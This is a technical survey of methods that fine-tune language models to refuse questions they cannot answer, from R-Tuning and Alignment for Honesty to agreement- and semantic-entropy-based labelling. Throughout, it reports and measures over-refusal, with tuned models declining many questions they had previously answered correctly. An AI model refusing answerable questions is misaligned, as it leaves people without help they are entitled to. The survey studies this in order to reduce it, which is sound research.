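# Methods after R-Tuning for teaching language models to refuse questions they cannot answer

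## What R-Tuning does and the problems it left

Developers train large language models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and it acquires most of the knowledge of the world stored in its parameters. In fine-tuning, developers train it on a far smaller set of examples, often questions paired with good answers, so that it responds usefully to requests. The resulting model answers almost anything, including questions it has no reliable knowledge about. Researchers call its fluent but false answers "hallucinations".

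Refusal-aware tuning fine-tunes a model to answer the questions it knows and refuse those it does not. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) is the usual starting point. It tests the model on its training questions, then trains it to say it is unsure on those it got wrong. Later methods mostly keep this outline and change the details of the steps.

### Why fine-tuning teaches guessing

Suppose a model has no information about where a minor politician was born, and a developer fine-tunes it on that question paired with the correct town. Training raises the probability of the town's name. Because the model has nothing to recall, it mostly learns to answer birthplace questions by naming a town without expressing doubt. If every example looks like this, none shows the model how to respond when it has no answer.

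Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, made this precise. Write $U$ for the set of training examples that go beyond the pretrained model's knowledge, each of them a question $q$ with a target $a$, and $\ell(P, a)$ for the training loss when the model's distribution of responses is $P$ and the target is $a$. The model can't lower its loss on these examples by knowing the answers, but it can still lower it by settling on one distribution of responses that does tolerably well across all of them:

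$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(q, a) \in U} \ell(P, a)$$

The distribution $P^{*}$ is the same for every question $q$. The hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model falls back on this "blind guess" whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B. One experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. When the unfamiliar training questions had only B or C as their answers, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between B and C. Another experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar, while a model trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar examples refused more often instead. A control model was trained on just as many "I don't know" targets, but they were assigned without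 regard to familiarity, and its refusals were unrelated to which questions it could answer.

That control is the reason "unknown" has to mean unknown to the particular model being trained. A list of hard questions written by a person, or taken from another model's mistakes, would teach this model to refuse some questions it can answer and to answer some it can't. The more such errors the list contains, the more it resembles the scattered labels. Kang and colleagues therefore measured familiarity on the pretrained model itself by sampling 12 answers to each trivia question and counting the wrong ones.

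Newer evidence supports this. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) classed the factual claims in a set of training responses as known or unknown, depending on whether the base model could recall them. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on versions of the data with different shares of known claims, each with the same 302 refusal examples. Asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained only on known claims refused 214 times, compared with 13 for an even mix and 4 for unknown claims alone. So the refusal examples had little effect when the rest of the data taught the model to state claims it didn't know. The known-only model's caution also meant fewer supported claims in its biographies, 2,679 against 4,268 from the even mix. This is one model and one dataset, but the comparison is well controlled.

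Besides encouraging guessing, fine-tuning on unknown facts can make a model fail questions it used to answer correctly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that training on a half-and-half mix of known and unknown facts lowered accuracy by about 15 points on known facts left out of the training data, while training on known facts alone barely lowered it. A million facts about invented places with city-like names lowered accuracy by 39 points, but the same number about random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. A learned habit of answering regardless wouldn't explain this difference, because any unfamiliar facts should then do the harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. Their definition of hallucination excludes questions the model could never answer, so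 the result doesn't overturn the account of blind guessing, but it adds a second reason to be careful about training on answers the model doesn't know.

Later stages of development can preserve the habit of guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare most benchmarks to an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Any guess with a non-zero chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so developers who optimize for the score get models that guess.

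### Correct, wrong, refused

Once refusal is an option, accuracy no longer fixes the error rate. Each response is correct, wrong or a refusal, and the three shares sum to one:

$$P_c + P_w + P_r = 1$$

Accuracy is $P_c$, the error rate is $P_w$ and the refusal rate is $P_r$. Answered precision, the share of attempted answers that are correct, is $P_c/(P_c + P_w)$. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of refusal methods by Wen, Yao and colleagues, also lists effective reliability, $P_c - P_w$, in which each wrong answer cancels a right one. The over-refusal rate is the refusal rate among questions the model should have answered, so it also requires a judgement about which questions those are.

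OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. Of the questions it answered, the newer model got about 46% right, compared with 24% for the older one. The newer model gets slightly fewer questions right overall but makes about a third as many errors, and nearly all of the difference comes from refusals.

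A method can therefore cut errors by refusing more. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. Answered precision has the same flaw, since a model can raise it by attempting only the easiest questions. Any paper claiming that a method "reduces hallucination" also needs to report how many correct answers the model kept.

### The procedure

R-Tuning starts with an ordinary set of questions and correct answers. The pretrained model answers each question once, and a script compares its answer with the correct one. For short-answer questions, the script checks whether the first few tokens of the output contain the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer. Questions where the answers match go into the certain set, $D_1$, and the rest go into the uncertain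 set, $D_0$.

The next step builds the training text. Every example keeps the correct answer from the key, including the examples the model got wrong. After the answer comes a fixed prompt asking whether the model is sure, and then "I am sure" for questions in $D_1$ or "I am unsure" for questions in $D_0$. Zhang and colleagues call this padding. Fine-tuning then minimizes the standard cross-entropy loss,

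$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}),$$

where the $t_i$ are tokens. Only the answer and the certainty text count towards the loss. The question's own tokens do not.

At test time, the model writes its answer, the same fixed prompt follows, and the model completes the phrase "I am". Its confidence is a weighted combination of the probability of the answer and the probability of the certainty expression.

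The appendix to *R-Tuning* describes a simpler form, replacement, which substitutes a refusal for the answer to every question in $D_0$. If the model gets Blaine Willenborg's birthplace wrong, the target under padding is "Miami" followed by "I am unsure", while under replacement it is one of 16 refusals such as "It is not known". Zhang and colleagues preferred padding because replacement discards correct answers that could be used for training, and because a padded model gives both an answer and a confidence, so one can set the cut-off for refusal afterwards.

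Most successors used replacement anyway. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, treat it as the standard form of the method, and later comparisons with "R-Tuning" are often with this version. Replacement gives the user a plain refusal instead of an answer with a disclaimer attached. The findings of Kaplan and colleagues suggest another advantage, although they did not test it. Padding trains the model on answers it doesn't know, and they found that the model got worse on facts it knew under that condition.

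### Average precision and the held-out results

A padded model always produces an answer, so Zhang and colleagues scored it with average precision (AP), a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Rank all the answers from most to least confident. Let $P(k)$ be the share of the top $k$ that are correct, and $R(k)$ the share of all correct answers that fall within the top $k$. In the usual indexing,

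$$\text{AP} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(R(k) - R(k-1)\big)\,P(k).$$

Suppose a model gives four answers, three of them right. If the wrong one ranks third, AP is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.92. If the wrong one ranks first, AP drops to about 0.64, although accuracy is 75% in both cases. A ranking unrelated to correctness gives an AP close to the accuracy.

The main experiments used two datasets. ParaRel, as Zhang and colleagues adapted it, has about 25,000 factual questions in 31 domains. They trained on questions from the first 15 domains and held out the other 16, and they split MMLU's subjects in half in the same way. The scores on the held-out domains, in per cent, were these:

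| Held-out test | Model | R-Tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.41 | 68.42 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-7B | 74.61 | 78.08 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-13B | 77.30 | 64.12 |
| MMLU | OpenLLaMA-3B | 24.75 | 26.08 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-7B | 68.69 | 66.38 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-13B | 77.41 | 67.38 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded from these experiments and a further one that refusal is a "meta-skill", something a model learns on one task and applies to others. Four of the six comparisons support this. R-Tuning's loss for OpenLLaMA-3B on MMLU means little, because both scores are near the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its loss for LLaMA-7B on ParaRel is harder to dismiss, because ordinary fine-tuning scored about three and a half points higher. R-Tuning's large lead for LLaMA-13B on ParaRel is due more to the baseline, which fell 14 points between the 7B and 13B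 models, than to R-Tuning's own gain of under 3 points. The scores have no error bars, so it is hard to know how much of this is noise.

A further experiment trained models on a mix of five datasets and held out a sixth, HaluEval-QA. R-Tuning did better on the held-out set at all three model sizes, by 1.7, 1.0 and 4.6 points. However, HaluEval-QA is not very different from the training data, because its questions come with a passage of relevant text, as do those of HotpotQA, one of the five training sets. On test questions from the training datasets, results were mixed, and LLaMA-7B lost about 10 points on both MMLU and WiCE, a test of whether evidence supports a claim.

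On tests made up entirely of questions that have no answer, such as ones about invented animals, models trained with R-Tuning also refused between 87% and 99% of the questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused at most 35%. But a model that refused every question would have scored 100% on these tests.

These 2023 results come from small models that are long outdated, and they matter mainly as a baseline for later work. Wen and colleagues contrast the meta-skill claim with a 2024 study by Feng and colleagues, which found that refusal-aware tuning transferred poorly between domains and between models.

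### What was left to fix

R-Tuning labels each question as certain or uncertain based on a single answer. If a model gets a question right on half of its attempts, it is mostly chance whether it is trained to say it is sure. Multiple choice makes this worse, because a model that knows nothing will still match the key on about a quarter of four-option questions, and all of those go into the certain set. Later methods sample several answers per question, and Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant, R-Tuning-U, that uses agreement between answers instead of the key.

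More samples don't help much if the label stays binary. A question the model gets right four times in ten and one it never gets right can both be labeled "unsure", so the training target doesn't distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues list this among their limitations. Three years later, Becker and colleagues acknowledge much the same problem with how they sort claims into known and unknown.

R-Tuning also sets every target before training starts, based on the model at that point. Training then changes the model, so some labels become outdated.

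Later papers most often criticize R-Tuning for over-refusal. Its loss has no term that weighs refusing a question the model could have answered against giving a wrong answer. With padding, one can still adjust the confidence cut-off after training, but replacement doesn't allow this. On held-out ParaRel domains, LLaMA-7B with replacement targets attempted 28.07% of the questions and got 69.54% of those right, while the ordinary fine-tuned model answered everything with 43.38% accuracy. As shares of all questions, errors fell from about 57% to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to under 20%.

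From the same results, we can roughly estimate that the tuned model refused nearly half of the questions that LLaMA-7B had answered correctly before tuning. The untuned model got 34.44% of these questions right. It scored 63.09% on the subset that the tuned model attempted, which accounts for 17.7 of those 34.4 percentage points. The other 16.7 points came from questions that the tuned model refused.

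Zhu and colleagues report similar losses from replacement, with accuracy falling from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Over-refusal does not explain all of such a drop. In their main comparison, ordinary fine-tuning with no refusal targets took LLaMA-3-8B from 40.3% correct on Natural Questions to 21.0%, and replacement took it to 17.2%, so most of the loss there came from fine-tuning itself. Their replacement data also held four refusals for every answer, which probably made the model more likely to refuse. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, also found over-refusal when they applied replacement to models that read retrieved documents before answering. Those models already refused too often when the documents were irrelevant, and the tuning made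 it worse.

Zhang and colleagues tried one remedy. After a first round of replacement training on half the data, they trained on the other half using the smaller of two losses, one for the correct answer and one for "unknown", so that the model could move towards whichever target was closer. On held-out ParaRel domains, LLaMA-7B then attempted 49.15% of the questions instead of 28.07%, but its precision on the questions it answered fell from 69.54% to 55.52%. They saw this as a trade-off that no fine-tuning method can avoid, because the model's knowledge is limited. But a model that refuses nearly half of the questions it could answer can still improve within that limit.

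## Alignment for Honesty: labels from ten sampled answers

R-Tuning decides whether a model knows something from a single attempt at the question. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) instead samples ten answers to each training question and builds the training targets from the model's sampled accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. It also proposes a refusal score that a model can't raise just by refusing more often.

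"Alignment for Honesty" defines an honest model narrowly, as one that answers the questions it knows and admits when it doesn't know. The method doesn't address whether a model ever misstates what it believes.

### The value function and the training cycle

Let $k(x)$ be 1 if the model knows the answer to question $x$ and −1 if it doesn't. Let $c(x, y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is correct, 0 if it is wrong and −1 if it is a refusal. The value of a response is then

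$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k(x)\cdot c(x, y) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A response scores 1 if it correctly answers a known question or refuses an unknown one, and 0 otherwise. Refusing a known question scores the same as answering it wrongly, so the objective counts over-refusal as a failure. A correct guess on an unknown question also scores 0.

Training takes the current model $M_t$ and this value function and produces the next model:

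$$M_{t+1} = f(M_t, v).$$

The function $k$ has to describe $M_t$, the model about to be trained. Researchers can't determine it from the pretraining data, because developers rarely publish that data and a model doesn't remember all of it. Yang and colleagues therefore test only whether $M_t$ can produce the right answer when asked.

*Alignment for Honesty* calls the step from $M_t$ to $M_{t+1}$ an iteration. Each iteration is a full alignment cycle of sampling answers, labelling questions, building a dataset and fine-tuning on it, rather than one small training update, as the word often means. The experiments run one cycle, from $M_0$ to $M_1$, although the notation suggests a long chain of models.

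### One question under three labelling schemes

Suppose the model answers a trivia question ten times and gets it right three times. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of turning the ten answers into training targets.

Absolute applies a knowledge threshold of 0.1, so a question counts as known if at least one of the ten answers is correct. Our question is well above the threshold, and its target is one of the model's own correct answers, picked at random. Only questions the model missed all ten times get a refusal as their target.

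Confidence keeps the threshold but begins each answer with a statement of how sure the model should be. The numerical version (Confidence-Num) uses a percentage, which would be about 30% for our question. The verbal version (Confidence-Verb) uses wording with six levels of confidence, and our question would get one of the lower levels.

Multisample drops the threshold and turns all ten responses into training examples. It keeps the three correct answers and replaces the seven wrong ones with refusals, so the same question appears ten times with conflicting targets.

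| Correct answers | Absolute | Confidence | Multisample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Refusal | Refusal | Ten refusals |
| 3 of 10 | Correct answer | Correct answer with a low-confidence opening | Three correct answers, seven refusals |
| 10 of 10 | Correct answer | Correct answer with a high-confidence opening | Ten correct answers |

Every scheme uses answers from the model itself, so unlike R-Tuning's padding, none of them trains the model to state a fact it couldn't produce.

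Multisample looks like the most faithful use of the samples, but it changes when the model refuses. Let $p$ be the sampled accuracy and $q$ the probability that the tuned model refuses. Leaving aside differences in wording, the average loss on the question is

$$-(1-p)\log q - p\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 1 - p$. The ideal tuned model therefore refuses our question 70% of the time. If a developer always takes its single most likely response, it refuses every time, and it does the same for any question with a sampled accuracy below one half. So Multisample in effect moves the threshold from 0.1 to somewhere near 0.5. Real training won't hit this exactly, because similar questions affect one another and because correct answers vary in wording more than a stock refusal does. Still, one would expect a Multisample model to refuse more than the others, including on questions where the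 untuned model's most likely answer was right.

Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of accuracy. Three correct out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy from about 11% to 60%. A question the model gets right one time in ten has a 35% chance of producing ten wrong answers, in which case Absolute trains the model to refuse it. If one correct answer is enough for a question to count as known, drawing more samples makes the label "unknown" rarer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drew 256 responses per question for its version of R-Tuning and assigned a refusal only if all were wrong. Under that rule, a question the model gets right one time in a hundred would usually count as known.

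### Scoring a model against its earlier self

To score the result, Yang and colleagues put the same test questions to the model before and after tuning and sort them into nine groups:

| Before tuning | Correct after | Wrong after | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $n_{cc}$ | $n_{cw}$ | $n_{cr}$ |
| Wrong | $n_{wc}$ | $n_{ww}$ | $n_{wr}$ |
| Refused | $n_{rc}$ | $n_{rw}$ | $n_{rr}$ |

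The over-conservativeness score is the share of previously correct questions that the tuned model refuses. It is a version of the over-refusal rate, with the untuned model's answers settling which questions the model ought to answer:

$$S_{\text{over}} = \frac{n_{cr}}{n_{cc} + n_{cw} + n_{cr}}$$

The prudence score takes the questions that the model got wrong or refused before and still doesn't get right, and asks how many of them it now refuses:

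$$S_{\text{prud}} = \frac{n_{wr} + n_{rr}}{n_{ww} + n_{wr} + n_{rw} + n_{rr}}$$

The honesty score averages the two, with over-conservativeness reversed so that higher is better:

$$S_{\text{hon}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(S_{\text{prud}} + 1 - S_{\text{over}}\big)$$

A model that never refuses has zero prudence and zero over-conservativeness, so its honesty score is ½(0 + 1), or 50 on a scale of 100. A model that always refuses also scores 50, and one that refuses at random scores 50 on average because its prudence and over-conservativeness are equal. A score of 50 therefore means that the model's refusals do not distinguish questions it can answer from those it cannot, and 75 is only halfway from there to perfect discrimination.

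The score doesn't penalize tuning that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. A question whose answer changes this way counts toward $n_{cw}$, which appears only in the denominator of over-conservativeness, so it slightly improves the score. Detecting damage to the model's knowledge therefore requires another measurement.

### Results for LLaMA2-Chat-13B

The main experiments fine-tuned LLaMA2-Chat-13B, a 2023 chat model from Meta, on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. Yang and colleagues tested it on other TriviaQA questions and on Non-AmbigQA, a set of real search queries with unambiguous answers. For comparison, they also gave the untuned model a prompt asking it to admit when it didn't know. The scores, in per cent, were these:

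| Method | TriviaQA: prudence | Over-cons. | Honesty | Non-AmbigQA: prudence | Over-cons. | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0 | 0 | 50.00 | 0.11 | 0 | 50.06 |
| Prompt only | 33.77 | 12.50 | 60.64 | 19.81 | 5.03 | 57.39 |
| Absolute | 47.70 | 9.94 | 68.88 | 30.98 | 9.80 | 60.59 |
| Confidence-Num | 61.11 | 12.38 | 74.37 | 47.30 | 12.22 | 67.54 |
| Confidence-Verb | 58.91 | 10.68 | 74.12 | 51.11 | 13.62 | 68.74 |
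| Multisample | 67.72 | 15.89 | 75.91 | 64.73 | 24.37 | 70.18 |

The most informative comparison is between Absolute and Confidence-Verb, which assign refusals to the same training questions and differ only in the words that open the other answers. On TriviaQA, Confidence-Verb scored 11 points higher than Absolute on prudence and less than one point higher on over-conservativeness. On Non-AmbigQA, the differences were 20 points and about four. Telling the model *how well* it knows each answer seems to help it learn the limits of its knowledge. This is good evidence for using sampled accuracy as a graded signal, and not just as a better way to choose between two labels.

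Multisample has the best honesty score on both datasets, but its lead on the held-out one, Non-AmbigQA, is less convincing because its over-conservativeness rose from 15.89 on TriviaQA to 24.37 there, while Confidence-Verb's rose only from 10.68 to 13.62. The untuned model answered 49.63% of the Non-AmbigQA questions correctly, or about 496 in every thousand. Of those 496, which the tuned model should still have answered, Multisample refused about 121 and Confidence-Verb about 68. Multisample lost 53 more correct answers but also converted at most 69 more failures into refusals. That makes it the better choice for someone who minds a wrong answer much more than a missing one. For a general assistant, Confidence-Verb may well be the better model despite its lower score.

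The shift in the effective threshold probably explains this. The untuned model got 73.71% of TriviaQA right, so Non-AmbigQA is harder for it and probably has more questions that it answers correctly only once or a few times in ten. Multisample tends towards refusing those questions. It also used ten times as many training examples as the other schemes, so its gains may not be due to the labels alone.

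Yang and colleagues built two further tests from clear cases. PUQA has 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which the model should not know, and PKQA has 1,000 questions that the untuned model answered correctly. Confidence-Verb refused 79.9% of PUQA and 3.6% of PKQA. Multisample refused more of both, 86.2% and 9.4%. Absolute refused only 34.2% of PUQA and 8.0% of PKQA, so training on its simpler labels made the model worse at separating unknown questions from known ones, even in clear cases.

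Another comparison model was trained to give the correct answer to each unknown question instead of a refusal. Its accuracy on PKQA dropped from 100% to 87.7%, although nothing in its training encouraged refusal. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that teaching a model new facts damages its knowledge of the facts it already has.

The training transferred much less well to multiple-choice questions than to other short factual questions. On MMLU, the TriviaQA-trained Confidence-Verb and Multisample models scored 50.79 and 52.69, barely above the 50 of a model that never refuses. When Yang and colleagues added MMLU questions to the training data, Multisample reached 67.17 but refused 44.61% of the questions it had previously got right. Confidence-Verb reached only 54.67. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), which uses reinforcement learning instead, also reports that supervised fine-tuning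 for honesty often generalizes poorly.

Training a model to refuse trivia could also make it worse at ordinary requests, such as writing or planning. Yang and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4 and Auto-J, an open model trained for grading, rate the helpfulness of responses from the untuned and tuned models. The scores fell too little after tuning to worry about. GPT-4 gave the untuned model 8.62, Confidence-Verb 8.61 and Multisample 8.56, while Auto-J gave them 5.56, 5.54 and 5.52.

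Yang and colleagues acknowledge that inferring what a model knows from its outputs is only an approximation. A model may know a fact that doesn't appear in any of the ten samples, or it may guess the right answer. They also leave long-form writing for future work. A long response can mix claims the model knows with claims it doesn't, so a single refusal is no longer a sensible target.

### Putting the grade into the loss

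Sampled accuracy can also control how strongly a model learns from each example. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) does this with a method called knowledge-weighted tuning. It samples $S = 5$ answers per question, each with different worked examples in the prompt, and another model grades them. It then multiplies the loss on each example by

$$w = \frac{S \times a + 1}{S + 1},$$

where $a$ is the sampled accuracy. A question the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. With ten samples, our three-in-ten question would have a weight of 4/11. The target is always the answer from the key, but if every sample was wrong, a special token meaning "I don't know" follows it. The model therefore still trains on facts it doesn't know, though only weakly.

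The paper compares this with a version of R-Tuning that uses the same token, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The share of correct answers that the model needlessly marked "I don't know" fell from 50.2% to 11.4% on HaluEval, from 75.3% to 21.6% on medical exam questions (MedQA) and from 44.4% to 3.7% on science questions (SciQ). Accuracy barely changed, because a correct answer counts whether or not the token follows it.

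Those are large reductions in over-refusal, but the new model also marks far fewer answers of any sort. From the published accuracy and precision figures, one can work out what share of *wrong* answers each method marked. R-Tuning marked about 90% on HaluEval, 90% on MedQA and 74% on SciQ. Knowledge-weighted tuning marked about 56%, 51% and 22%. Averaging the two kinds of success, as the honesty score does, gives these approximate results:

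| Dataset | R-Tuning | Knowledge-weighted tuning |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 70 | 73 |
| MedQA | 57 | 65 |
| SciQ | 65 | 59 |

By this measure, the newer method does better on two datasets and worse on the third. Much of the difference in over-refusal probably comes from its stricter rule for calling a question unknown, not from the weights. The newer method requires five wrong answers out of five, while the older one requires only one out of one.

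### What a second cycle would change

Labels taken from $M_0$ don't fully describe $M_1$, so a second cycle would relabel the questions using ten new answers to each question from $M_1$. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, measured how much labels change after fine-tuning, although they trained models only to answer, not to refuse. They sorted 169,164 training questions by how reliably a model answered them correctly, fine-tuned it on those it answered correctly with some prompts but not others, and then sorted all the questions again.

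A question counts as known here if the model's most likely answer was right under at least one of ten prompts. For Qwen2-7B, about 16% of the known questions became unknown after training, and 11% of the unknown ones became known. For LLaMA3-8B, the figures were 4% and 18%. Some of this change is sampling noise, but Li and colleagues retested the untuned model and attributed a significant portion of the change to training. So roughly one label in eight or nine was out of date after one round of fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues blame part of the over-refusal in tuned models on such stale labels, because training can make a model able to answer a question whose target is still "I don't know".

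Li and colleagues then trained on the questions that had moved into the partly known group, mixing in some well-known ones to limit forgetting. This second stage increased the knowledge the model gained from fine-tuning by 24%. Test accuracy stayed at 33.8% after further rounds.

Relabelling is harder once a model has learned to refuse. If $M_1$ refuses a question in all ten samples, its sampled accuracy is zero and the question keeps its "unknown" label, even if $M_0$ could answer it. A second cycle would correct the labels of questions that $M_1$ still attempts but make its over-refusals permanent. To avoid this, a developer would have to relabel using answers sampled with refusal switched off. This is easy with the special token in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, because the developer can block it during sampling.

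The scores compare each model only with the one before, so measuring the total effect of several cycles would also require a comparison with the original model, $M_0$. Suppose that each of two cycles makes the model refuse 10% of the questions it could still answer, and nothing else changes. The over-conservativeness score would be 10 after each cycle, but the final model would refuse 19% of the questions $M_0$ could answer.

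Multisample might also drift towards refusal. A model that learned Multisample's mix of three answers and seven refusals exactly would generate the same mix in the next cycle, but training a model on its own outputs tends to make its most likely responses even more likely. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tracked entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's answers are, over several rounds of such training. With common settings, the model kept only about 80% of its entropy per round. Entropy stayed flat when the model sampled from its full distribution and trained on each answer only once. The experiment didn't involve refusals, but the same process would push a 70% refusal rate closer to 100%.

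Two studies ran several cycles of training aimed at recognizing limits, and the gains shrank in both. In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite ordinary questions into unanswerable ones, explain what was wrong with them, filter the results and train on what was left. They stopped after three rounds because a fourth brought no significant improvement. On one test set, with GPT-4 as judge, the third-round version of Vicuna, an open chat model, won 62.5% of comparisons with the first-round version and 52.2% with the second-round version. Their questions have false premises or missing information, so nobody could answer them, and the labels don't depend on what the model knows.

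In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) ran 30 cycles of reinforcement learning in which a model invented tasks and judged eight times whether it could do each one. They rewarded the model for making judgements that agreed with each other. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of this consistency rose from 33.56% to 36.78% in the first five cycles and to 43.12% after 25, then slipped to 42.99% after 30. The "28%" gain in the abstract is relative to the starting score, and equals about 9.5 percentage points. The model also learned to invent tasks on which its judgements easily agreed, so Kale and Dhami had to filter those out. The training used no answer key, so a model could score well by being consistently wrong about its abilities, although its results on a separate set of answerable and unanswerable questions also improved.

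Neither study relabels factual questions as known or unknown after each cycle, so we can only guess how much this would improve Yang and colleagues' method. Li and colleagues' evidence suggests that a second cycle would correct a fair number of labels and a third would add little. Reinforcement learning methods such as TruthRL avoid separate cycles by grading the current model's answers throughout training.

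## Labels from agreement between answers, without an answer key

Yang and colleagues sample ten answers to each question, but the samples only become labels once someone compares them with an answer key, and for many questions nobody has one. Agreement between the answers offers a way round this. A model that has stored a fact tends to repeat it from sample to sample, while a model that is guessing tends to vary. A developer can therefore label a question as known when the answers match and unknown when they don't, without checking any of them. (*Rejection Improves Reliability* also uses agreement to build preference pairs, and Zhu and colleagues use a measure of certainty to filter training data.)

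Agreement can be high when sampled accuracy is low. If a model gives the right answer three times in ten and the same wrong answer the other seven times, its sampled accuracy is 30%, but 70% of its answers agree. How well agreement labels work depends on how often this happens.

### R-Tuning-U

Zhang and colleagues tried the idea in a variant of their method called R-Tuning-U. They sample ten answers to each training question at temperature 0.7 (a higher temperature makes sampling more random) and compute the entropy of the distinct answers,

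$$u = -\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the ten samples that give answer $j$. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0. If nine match and one differs, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.325. A split of four, three and three gives −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.089. Ten different answers give the maximum, ln 10, which is about 2.303. The half of the questions with the highest entropy go into the uncertain set, and the rest go into the certain set.

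This 50% cut stays the same no matter how many questions the model can answer. If the model can answer 90% of them, at least 40% of the dataset will be questions it can answer but that are labeled "unsure". If it can answer only 10%, at least 40% will be questions it can't answer but that are labeled "sure". On an easy dataset, the model may also give ten identical answers to more than half of the questions, and the cut then has to separate questions with exactly the same entropy.

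If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is also zero, so the question goes into the certain set. Padding makes this worse, because it trains the model to give the correct answer, which it didn't have, followed by "I am sure". The split needs no answer key, but the training targets in both halves of the data contain the correct answer from the key, so a developer without one would need different targets.

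Even so, R-Tuning-U compares well with the supervised version on held-out ParaRel domains. The average precision scores, in per cent, were these:

| Held-out test | Model | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.41 | 71.98 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-7B | 74.61 | 76.44 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-13B | 77.30 | 80.87 |
| MMLU | OpenLLaMA-3B | 24.75 | 25.52 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-7B | 68.69 | 67.70 |
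| MMLU | LLaMA-13B | 77.41 | 72.66 |

R-Tuning-U was better at all three sizes on ParaRel, though LLaMA-7B fell short of the 78.08 it reached with ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU it was worse at two of the three sizes, and it scored at chance level at the size where it was better. Agreement may be less reliable on multiple-choice questions, because a model can keep choosing the same position in the list regardless of which answer is there. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%.

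Zhang and colleagues also tried measuring agreement at test time instead of using it to label training data. They sampled ten answers per question from an ordinarily fine-tuned model and used the share that gave the most common answer as its confidence. R-Tuning-U scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 4 to 12 points on held-out ParaRel. This surprised them, since a direct measurement on the test question ought to beat a learned estimate. The metric may partly explain the result, because it ranks answers by confidence. A share of ten samples can take only ten values, so many answers tie, whereas R-Tuning-U's confidence varies continuously.

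### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting distinct strings breaks down when answers are full sentences. "Paris is France's capital" and "The capital of France is Paris" are two strings with one meaning. A model that gives each of them five times gets an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693, on a fact it knows perfectly well. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, avoided this with a measure that Kuhn and colleagues had introduced in 2023. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and then computes the entropy of the groups. The procedure is as follows:

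1. Sample one standard answer at temperature 0.1 and ten more at temperature 1.0.
2. Ask a second model whether one answer entails another, given the question. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups $C_1, \ldots, C_m$, with $M = 10$:

$$SE(q) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|C_i|}{M} \ln \frac{|C_i|}{M}$$

4. If $SE(q)$ is above a threshold $\tau$, make "I don't know the answer" the target. Otherwise, use the model's own standard answer.
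5. Fine-tune on these targets with the usual cross-entropy loss.

Neither target comes from an answer key, so this removes R-Tuning-U's dependence on correct answers. But as in Yang and colleagues' method, the model may now train on its own mistakes instead of on facts it couldn't produce.

The threshold replaces the 50% cutoff. Tjandra and colleagues tried nine values from 0.25 to 2.25. At 0.25, the model learns to refuse if even one of the ten answers differs in meaning from the rest, and at 2.25 it learns to refuse only if all ten mean different things. They picked the value that worked best on 500 validation questions whose answers they had graded, so the method does use some correctness labels, but only to set the threshold.

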